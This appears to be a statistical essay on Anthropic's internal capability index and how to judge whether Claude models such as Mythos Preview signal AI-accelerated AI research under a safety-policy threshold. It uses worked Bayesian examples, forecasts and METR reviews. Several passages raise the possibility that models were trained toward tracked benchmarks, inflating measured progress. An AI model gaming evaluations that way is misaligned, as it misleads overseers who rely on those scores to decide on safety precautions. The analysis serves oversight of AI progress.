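Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. To look for such an acceleration, the company needed one capability score per model, so it applied Epoch AI's method for the ECI, added its own test results, and called the score the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so an AECI of 160 doesn't correspond to a public ECI of 160.

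Anthropic scores each model at several settings and keeps only the highest result. Using only record-setting models, it fits one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, then calculates the ratio of the two slopes. It did this three times, once with the breakpoint at each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview. The slopes in the table come from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method and chart.

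| Breakpoint | Models on the later line | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

### Why the ratio varied so much

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope is calculated from only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. If each AECI score has a standard error of 2 points, about what Anthropic's intervals for its recent models imply, the 95% range for the later slope is 34 to 101 points per year. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one could then be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.4.

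The ratio also depends on how soon after the breakpoint the analyst calculates it. If the breakpoint model lies on the old line and a model released *T* years later lies *J* points above it, a line through the two has the slope ratio

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{b\,T}$$

where *b* is the old slope. Nine days after the first card, in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave the old slope as 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line. With these values the ratio is about 3.6 after 61 days. If the same model had arrived six months after the breakpoint, still 5.8 points above the line, the ratio would have been 1.9, and after a year 1.4.

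The date is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the method whether it plotted Mythos Preview at its announcement or at the start of internal use, six weeks earlier. An outside reader who measured the chart by eye put the gain over Opus 4.6 at about eight points. That works out to 48 points a year over the 61 days to the announcement, or 154 over the 19 days to the start of internal use. The published slope of 67.4 matches neither rate well, so it doesn't settle which date Anthropic used.

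To check the result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and says this confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable. In the card's conclusion, however, it says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. Perhaps every variant showed a bend and only the size differed. Anthropic also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. This is a sensible test for false alarms, but Anthropic gives no figures from it.

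Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Anthropic kept the set it normally tracks, which it acknowledges is also a selection. If it also trains its models harder toward those tests, the AECI will overstate their progress, and outsiders can't check for this on internal benchmarks.

According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, Anthropic also made a mistake in the scale by setting the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 instead of the first, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The error shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it changes the scores but not the ratio between two slopes.

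### Did AI assistance cause the bend?

All three ratios were near or above two, so Anthropic could not conclude from the slope alone that Mythos Preview was below the company's threshold. It reached that conclusion partly because it attributes the bend to advances by human researchers.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people who made those advances. They confirmed that the older, weaker AI models available at the time had given no significant help. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail, but says it can't substantiate the claim publicly because the research is sensitive. The public therefore has to take the main reason for ruling out AI assistance on trust, from a company with an interest in the answer.

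Other evidence comes from a staff survey about Mythos Preview. Respondents thought the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so overall progress speeds up much less. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the reported one. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that implies

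$$40^{e} = 2, \qquad e \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

and a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times. By the same formula, a gain of only 5.6 times would then be enough for a doubling. METR suspects that the fourfold figure was too high in the first place, according to the September card from Anthropic. The survey was an informal, opt-in poll, so it can't carry much weight on either side.

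Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

Its remaining argument is that any AI help that went into Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, and that the effect of Mythos Preview itself could only show in its successors. This is true, but it affects which model deserves the credit, not whether AI contributed to the bend. It does suggest a useful test. If Mythos Preview greatly sped up Anthropic's research, later models should move further and further above the old line.

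In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi argues that Mythos Preview was above trend because it could make use of its extra size, and adds that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. If size is the reason, the result reflects the jump in level that any new, larger tier brings. This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, since training a larger model successfully may require research advances.

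### What the later models scored

Axios reported that Opus 4.7 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a number of benchmarks, but its AECI score was only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error. Opus 4.8 was also on the line. Both models belong to the smaller Opus class, so their scores are compatible with a jump limited to the Mythos class.

The next three models are more informative. The last column gives the scores that Anthropic recalculated together in September.

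| Model | System card | AECI in that card | 95% interval | AECI in the September fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 162.0 |

The September fit shows that Anthropic gained 1.3 points between July and September, but the scores in each model's own card show no progress. The results differ because refitting the index with new data lowered the earlier scores. Mythos 5's score, for example, fell by 1.8 points. Such shifts are well within the intervals, as Anthropic notes, but they are as large as the differences between the models.

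Anthropic's June card confusingly describes Mythos 5 as both on trend and above trend. The summary places the model on the expected trendline and the conclusion places it on the established one, but the detailed section puts it above the historical line by about as much as Mythos Preview. Both can be right, the detailed section explains, because Mythos 5 was above the line through the older models but on a parallel line that started from Mythos Preview's higher level. METR's preliminary tests, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, were consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement".

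### A higher level or a steeper slope?

In the June fit, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, so Mythos 5, announced 63 days later, was 2.4 points higher. That is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. One new model is too little evidence for that conclusion. At 1.86 times the old pace, Mythos 5 would have gained 4.4 points, and the two-point difference from the actual gain is smaller than the error in either score.

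The September results are a better test. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 in the same fit, bringing the total gain since Mythos Preview to 4.9 points in 147 days.

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Expected gain by September |
|---|---|
| Old slope of 13.6 points a year | 5.5 |
| 1.86 times the old slope | 10.2 |
| 4.3 times the old slope | 23.5 |
| Measured gain | 4.9 |

With a standard error of 2 points per model, the 95% range for the measured gain runs from about −0.6 to 10.4. This range clearly excludes the highest ratio but just includes the lowest. Anthropic concluded in September that the jump had been a "one-time event" that moved the whole line upward. For the models it had released by then, this is the better reading, but it is far from certain.

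The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items produces only half the spread that a new set of items would. If the AECI behaves the same way and Anthropic makes no correction, the intervals should be about twice as wide. Part of that extra error would cancel in a comparison of two models tested on the same benchmarks.

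In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line, by a margin similar to the Mythos models', and called the picture "not conclusive". In a little over three months, the Opus class moved from one point above the line to about five. The line rose by almost four points in that time, so Opus models gained nearly eight points, about twice the old pace. This could be the same jump reaching the smaller class a few months late, for example because Anthropic applied the same research advances to it. It could also be the start of a faster trend.

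Later evidence from outside the AECI points toward more than one jump. METR's slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic covers the period since October 2025, and Mythos Preview arrived about halfway through it. For models spread evenly over a year, a single jump of *J* points in the middle adds 1.5*J* to the fitted slope. A jump of 5.8 points would therefore raise the slope from 13.6 points a year to 22.3, a ratio of 1.6, even with the same pace before and after the jump. If METR's index has similar units, one jump could account for most of its ratio, but the unreleased models METR examined are harder to explain that way.

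Claude Fable 5.2's eight-point gain over Fable 5.1 on the public ECI could be another one-off jump. But if Anthropic keeps producing such jumps every six or seven months, together they amount to a steeper trend.

### Could easy benchmarks hide further gains?

Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic calls the shortage of harder ones a bottleneck. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 in the logistic formula, a model at 160 should score 98.2% and a model at 165 should score 99.3%. Chance or a few flawed questions can easily hide that difference. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 160, the same two models would score 50% and 73%.

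A real example is Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did about equally well, with average speedups of 70 and 69 times. Anthropic then made a harder version that starts from code it had already optimised. This version showed a large difference that the easier one did not show, with Opus 5 achieving 14.2 times and Mythos 5 achieving 8.4 times.

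The intervals for the newest models are also lopsided. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above it. At the upper end, the model would be about 12 points above the old line instead of five. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for similar tasks.

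Another internal test shows no sign of large hidden gains. In Anthropic's CoBench, models try to find the causes of technical problems that the company's engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, and higher scores were still possible. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 may have done worse because it tends to run shorter investigations. A shortage of hard benchmarks could therefore hide some acceleration, but the shortage isn't evidence that progress accelerated.

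### The same model on other measures

A jump of 5.8 AECI points equals about five months of progress at the old pace. The jump was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks into an index, and most of them measure how well models build exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

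Outside testers of an early version reported similar strength. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, though its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

The gap between two models can look larger on one cybersecurity measure than on another. ExploitBench tests attacks on the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome, and divides each attack into 16 steps. When prompted to keep trying, Opus 4.8 completed an average of 5.6 steps and Mythos 5 completed 10.8, about twice as many. But Opus 4.8 produced only two complete exploits across all its runs, while Mythos 5 produced 132. A complete exploit requires every essential step, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-total failure into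 frequent success.

Mythos Preview hardly stands out on the task of speeding up a small model's training. Anthropic found in June that earlier results had depended on the type of processor, so it retested all its recent models on the same hardware. Opus 4.5 achieved a 16-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 a 31-fold speedup and Mythos Preview a 61-fold speedup. The speedup roughly doubled from each model to the next, and the releases were about two months apart. Taken alone, this test shows fast, steady progress with no clear bend in the trend.

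Naam converted AECI scores to Epoch's public scale, reportedly with the help of a Claude Opus model, and found a smaller jump for Mythos Preview. At least one of the converted scores, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match Epoch's published value, so the conversion is weak evidence that the jump was exaggerated.

### From one jump to a one-month doubling time

Several readers used the AECI to predict Mythos Preview's time horizon, which METR could later estimate only as at least 16 hours. One of them, abstatisticalconsulting, read the scores off Anthropic's chart and related them to METR's published horizons. The fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon, and predicted 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 for Opus 4.7. METR's suite had too few long tasks to test the 40-hour prediction properly. The predicted 80% horizons, 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview and 2.6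 for Opus 4.7, are easier to check.

An essay on the forum LessWrong went much further. It took three as a rough middle of Anthropic's range of slope ratios. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months, so a threefold speedup would mean one doubling a month. The essay also estimated that Mythos Preview already had a horizon of 87 hours. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would bring that to about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

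The estimate of 87 hours depends heavily on the ratio of 4.28, the least reliable of the three. The author started from a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and used the ratio to convert two months into almost nine months of ordinary progress, or 2.9 doublings. The author also read a gain of about eight points off the chart. At five points per doubling, that gain is only 1.6 doublings, which gives a horizon of 36 hours.

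The author offered the one-month doubling time as a scenario but did not consider it likely. The essay warns that the scores are very uncertain, that Anthropic could easily have announced the model much earlier or later, and that there are too few data points to extrapolate confidently. The author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. In a later discussion of the essay, a commenter pointed out that Opus 4.7 had continued the old trend, and the author agreed to take this into account.

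If the horizon had doubled every month from 87 hours in April, it would have reached about 2,800 hours by September. That is 70 times the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra, and the different developer and task suite can't explain a gap that large.

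## How far should one new result change an estimate of the trend?

How much a surprising score should change an estimate depends on how likely the score was under each possible explanation. An analyst can calculate what the old trend predicts for the new model, measure how far the score lies from that prediction, and then compare the explanations. The examples below use index points, but the same method works for the logarithm of a time horizon.

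### What the old trend predicts

The prediction for a new model is the height of the old line at its release date. The range around it has to cover measurement error, the usual departures of models from the trend, and uncertainty about the line itself. If *n* earlier models scatter around a straight line with standard deviation *s*, the prediction has a standard deviation of

$$s_{\text{pred}} = s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

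where *t* is the new model's release date and *t̄* is the average date of the earlier ones. The 1 under the root stands for the new model's own scatter. The other two terms stand for the uncertainty of the line, which grows as the analyst extends it further.

With eight evenly spaced models over two years and a spread of 2 points around the trend line, the standard deviation of the prediction error for the next model is 2.5 points. Eight models also give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% range extends 6.2 points above and below the line. An analyst who treated the line and the spread as known exactly would calculate only 3.9 points, and would mistake a model five points above the line for a break in the trend.

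The analyst also has to fit the line without the new model. Adding it to these eight would move the end of the line 38% of the way toward its score, shrinking a 5.8-point gap between the line and the score to 3.6 points.

According to METR, measurement error in time horizons has historically been about a factor of two in either direction, even without any departure from the trend. Suppose the frontier horizon is four hours and doubles every four months. A model released four months later should have a horizon of eight hours, but measurement error could give a result from four to 16 hours. Taken at face value, four hours would mean no progress, and 16 hours would mean the pace had doubled.

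The range is reliable only if the causes of progress stay the same. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers were just starting to adopt reasoning models.

### A worked example

Suppose the old trend rises 14 points a year and a new model lands 5.8 points above it, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's index. The trend may be unchanged, its pace may have doubled two months ago, or it may have made a one-off jump of five points. If the pace doubled, the trend would now be only 2.3 points above the old line.

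Each explanation gets a prior, which is its probability before the result. The analyst multiplies it by

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2s^2}$$

where *x* is the observed gap, *μ* is the gap that the explanation predicts, and *s* is the total spread. With a spread of 2 points, this factor is 0.015 for no change, 0.216 for a doubled pace and 0.923 for a jump. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.012, 0.022 and 0.092. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

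| Explanation | Expected gap | Prior | After the result, spread 2 | After the result, spread 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 80% | about 10% | about 41% |
| Pace doubled two months ago | 2.3 | 10% | about 17% | about 19% |
| One-off jump | 5 | 10% | about 73% | about 40% |

The last column applies if measurement error and the models' own departures from the trend each have a standard deviation of 2 points, which makes the total standard deviation √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. An analyst who left out either source of variation would be far too confident that the trend had changed.

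Even with the smaller spread, the result is much stronger evidence that something changed than that the pace doubled. The probability of some change rises from 20% to about 90%, but the probability of a doubled pace rises only from 10% to 17%, because a faster pace would have had too little time to produce such a large gap.

With the larger spread, an unchanged trend would produce a gap of at least 5.8 points only 2% of the time. That doesn't make it 98% certain that the trend changed, because such changes are rare. Also, if developers release ten frontier models a year, the probability that at least one lands this far above an unchanged trend by chance is about 18%.

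The exact percentages depend on assumptions that another analyst could reasonably change. The five-point jump fits well partly because its assumed size is close to the observed gap. If the jump's size could vary around five points with a standard deviation of 3, its probability in the last column would fall from 40% to 32%. A sceptic who started at 95% for no change, and split the remaining 5% equally among the other possibilities, would still put no change at 76% after the result.

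Past data give a rough guide to the priors. Epoch AI found one bend in about four years of ECI results, or one in 24 two-month periods, so 10% may be too high for a doubling in any particular two months. But the chance of a change may be higher now that AI is helping with AI research. People with different priors should react differently to the same evidence. After METR's November report on Anthropic, thezvi changed his views only slightly because he already expected a large acceleration. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

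### What the next models add

A steeper slope keeps widening the gap above the old line, whereas a jump leaves it constant.

| Months since the change | Expected gap if the pace doubled | Expected gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 5 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 5 |

A model released only four months after the change can help show whether anything changed, but it is little help in telling a jump from a faster pace, because the expected score is nearly the same in both cases that early.

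Suppose the next model arrives eight months after the change. If it scores 5 points above the old line, the probabilities in the last column of the earlier table become about 16% for no change, 11% for a doubled pace and 73% for a jump. If it scores 9.3 points above, they become about 1%, 61% and 39%. These figures assume that the two models' errors are independent. If both models come from the same developer, they probably share some errors, so the second result should change the probabilities less.

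### Why the next result is usually less extreme

A model that scores far above the trend line probably has a real advantage and also had good luck on the test. If the trend hasn't changed, and test luck and real differences between models each have a standard deviation of 2 points, each accounts for about half of the 5.8-point gap on average. The same model should score about 2.9 points above the line on a completely new test.

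The next model should land on the trend line if its errors are unrelated to the first model's. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, it should land about 1.7 points above the line. Statisticians call this drop back toward the line regression toward the mean, and it doesn't show that progress has slowed.

In practice, the analyst doesn't know whether the trend has changed and has to average over the explanations. With the larger spread, the forecast for a model released two months later is

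$$0.41\times 0 + 0.19\times 4.7 + 0.40\times 5 \approx 2.9$$

points above the old line. The line itself rises 2.3 points in those two months, so the forecast is 0.6 points below the record. A slightly lower score would be entirely normal, but people who compared only the two models might conclude that progress had stalled.

### When a model disappoints

The same calculation applies to claims that progress has stalled. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 only matched GPT-5 on the ECI, which put it more than four points below the trend. A line through the two models' scores would have shown no progress for three and a half months.

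Suppose an analyst had given a 10% chance that progress stopped with GPT-5 and a 90% chance that it continued at the usual pace. With a spread of 2.4 points, about what Epoch's published range implies, Opus 4.5's score would have raised the probability of a stall to 36%, a substantial increase that still left continued progress more likely.

Opus 4.5's record time horizon was already evidence against a stall, and ten weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a much longer time horizon. By October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was about 16 points above the ECI level where progress had supposedly stopped. Epoch fitted its trend line partly to these later results, so an analyst in November 2025 would have had a less certain line for comparison.

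### Rules set before the result

A rule written in advance makes it harder to choose whichever explanation fits best after an impressive release. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the one in Anthropic's safety policy. The company's threshold for accelerated research requires, among other things, that a year bring as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. Automation, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

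When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it looked for a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and did not find one. Requiring the acceleration to last protects against overreacting to one exceptional model, and requiring that AI caused it excludes jumps with other causes, such as a larger training run. Anthropic's internal measures of AI assistance also showed no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. AI helped Anthropic mostly with carrying out engineering work rather than with research judgement.

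When an estimate is close to a fixed threshold, deciding whether the threshold has been crossed still takes judgement. Anthropic said in its August risk report that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

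When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on historical data, they estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they used. It would make little sense to treat 1.95 and 2.05 as opposite findings, because the error is much larger than the difference between them.

A better rule would state how probable an acceleration of a given size must be before anyone acts on it. If the error in METR's later estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 40% probability that the true ratio exceeds two. That probability leaves out uncertainty about the method, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis.

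Anthropic's rule also allows the company to act on what it expects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Allowing expectations lets the company act sooner but makes the rule harder for outsiders to check.

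Forecasts recorded in advance can provide an independent check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

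Whether METR's result for an early version of Mythos Preview was surprisingly high or low depended on the forecast it was compared with. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, which was already close to the experts' forecast for December. Their forecast, which implied one doubling about every seven months, now looked too low. But the record was out of date when the survey opened, because Anthropic had announced the model 13 days earlier. The result was far below the 5.5 hours that a reader of Anthropic's chart had predicted from the model's AECI score.

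A median forecast alone can't show how surprising a result is, so forecasters should also record a range and, ideally, how particular results would change their forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about such changes. The median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up threefold before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These medians would rise to 20.5% and 18% if AI did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects.

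Taken at face value, this evidence would multiply the superforecasters' odds by 2.5 and barely change the experts'. Both groups thought above-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be weak evidence. Many expected such scores by 2027 anyway, and a result that is likely under every explanation does little to distinguish between them. The sample was very small, but the method is useful because people commit to an interpretation before they see the result.

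Recorded forecasts also show that people sometimes overestimate AI progress, as well as underestimate it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions for 2025. Progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was faster than the combined forecast. But three forecasters did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected more progress than there was.

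### The case against waiting

Waiting for more models improves the estimate, but the delay can be harmful if the acceleration is real. With one frontier model a month, it takes about six months to detect a doubled pace reliably. In that time, models would gain 14 points, which used to take a year. If better models then speed up research again, each further month of waiting is more harmful than the last.

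Benchmark results also arrive late. By the time a company tests a model, the research behind it is finished, and the company may already be using a better model internally. Zinner found that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened. If Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR considers plausible, almost four months passed before the company's announcement. At twice the old pace, progress in that time would equal nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

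A rule for revising an estimate can also be tied to the wrong event. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research at an earlier stage. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers doesn't rule out that it already makes them much faster.

These are strong reasons to act before the evidence is conclusive. They are not reasons to exaggerate the evidence. Let *p* be the probability of acceleration, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *L* the loss it would prevent if the acceleration is real. The precaution is worth taking when

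$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

A precaution that costs 3 units and would prevent a loss of 20 is worth taking at any probability above 15%. In the worked example, the new result raises the probability of a doubled pace from 10% to 19%, which is enough to justify the precaution. It is not enough to justify one that costs 10 units to prevent the same loss, which would require a probability above 50%.

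Bringing the next evaluation forward, tightening security or planning for a pause may fall into the first group. A long halt to training probably falls into the second, unless the possible loss is much larger. Precautions that are easy to reverse are especially suitable responses to weak signals, because they can be dropped if later results show they are no longer needed.

Ho and colleagues hope their index can give the world more time to respond to an acceleration in AI progress. If the pace of progress doubles in one period out of ten, and the index has its average false alarm rate, an alarm means only a 23% chance that progress has accelerated. Responding to an alarm is then worthwhile only if the response would prevent a loss more than 4.4 times its own cost. At 14%, the lowest false alarm rate in their simulations, the loss would have to be more than 2.3 times the cost.

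Frequent false alarms also make people less willing to respond to later ones. But a threshold strict enough to avoid nearly all false alarms would miss many real accelerations or detect them late. Which error is worse depends on what someone would do after an alarm, so a government preparing for emergencies can reasonably use a lower threshold than a company deciding whether to stop a training run. Both should start from the same estimate of the probability that progress has accelerated. Someone who reports an acceleration as established because precautions take little effort misleads everyone whose decisions have different consequences.

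### Evidence that can settle a case sooner

Repeating the test is often the fastest check. In the worked example, removing all measurement error would reduce the spread from 2.8 to 2. If the gap stayed at 5.8 points, the probability of no change would then fall from 41% to about 10%. If the gap shrank to 2.9 points, that probability would rise to about 65%. Results on other benchmarks, preferably ones developers could not have trained toward, would show whether the advantage is broad.

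Data on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can help identify a jump. Ho and colleagues relate compute *F* to capability *C* by

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *b* measures the quality of the training methods. Their estimate of *k* is 0.168, on a scale where the frontier gains about 0.55 units a year. If that equals 14 points on the index, a five-point jump would require about 3.2 times as much compute as the trend would suggest, with no improvement in methods. If a developer revealed that it had used about that much, the analyst would have a good explanation for the jump and less reason to expect a faster pace.

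This estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the required increase ranges from 2.7 to 5.1 times depending on the family. The same method can estimate how fast training methods improve, but its estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed range from none to 50-fold, which is far too imprecise to detect a doubling.

METR had better data on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the company's acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. METR considers that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. An acceleration driven by AI is more likely to continue than one driven by a single large training run, so this evidence favours a steeper slope over a jump.

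Data on research productivity could show an acceleration before the resulting models appear, but they are easy to misread. In an informal poll in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considers such polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

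Counts of code have a similar problem, as the discussion of an analysis by Kwa illustrates. If coding takes a share *f* of the work and becomes *v* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, total output increases by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f+f/v}$$

If coding is half the work, making it eight times as fast multiplies output by only 1.8, and even instant coding would at most double it. Researchers may also write extra code to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Data on completed experiments and the improvements they led to would therefore be more informative than lines of code.

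Revenue is another possible signal. Todd calculated in the spring that frontier companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up.
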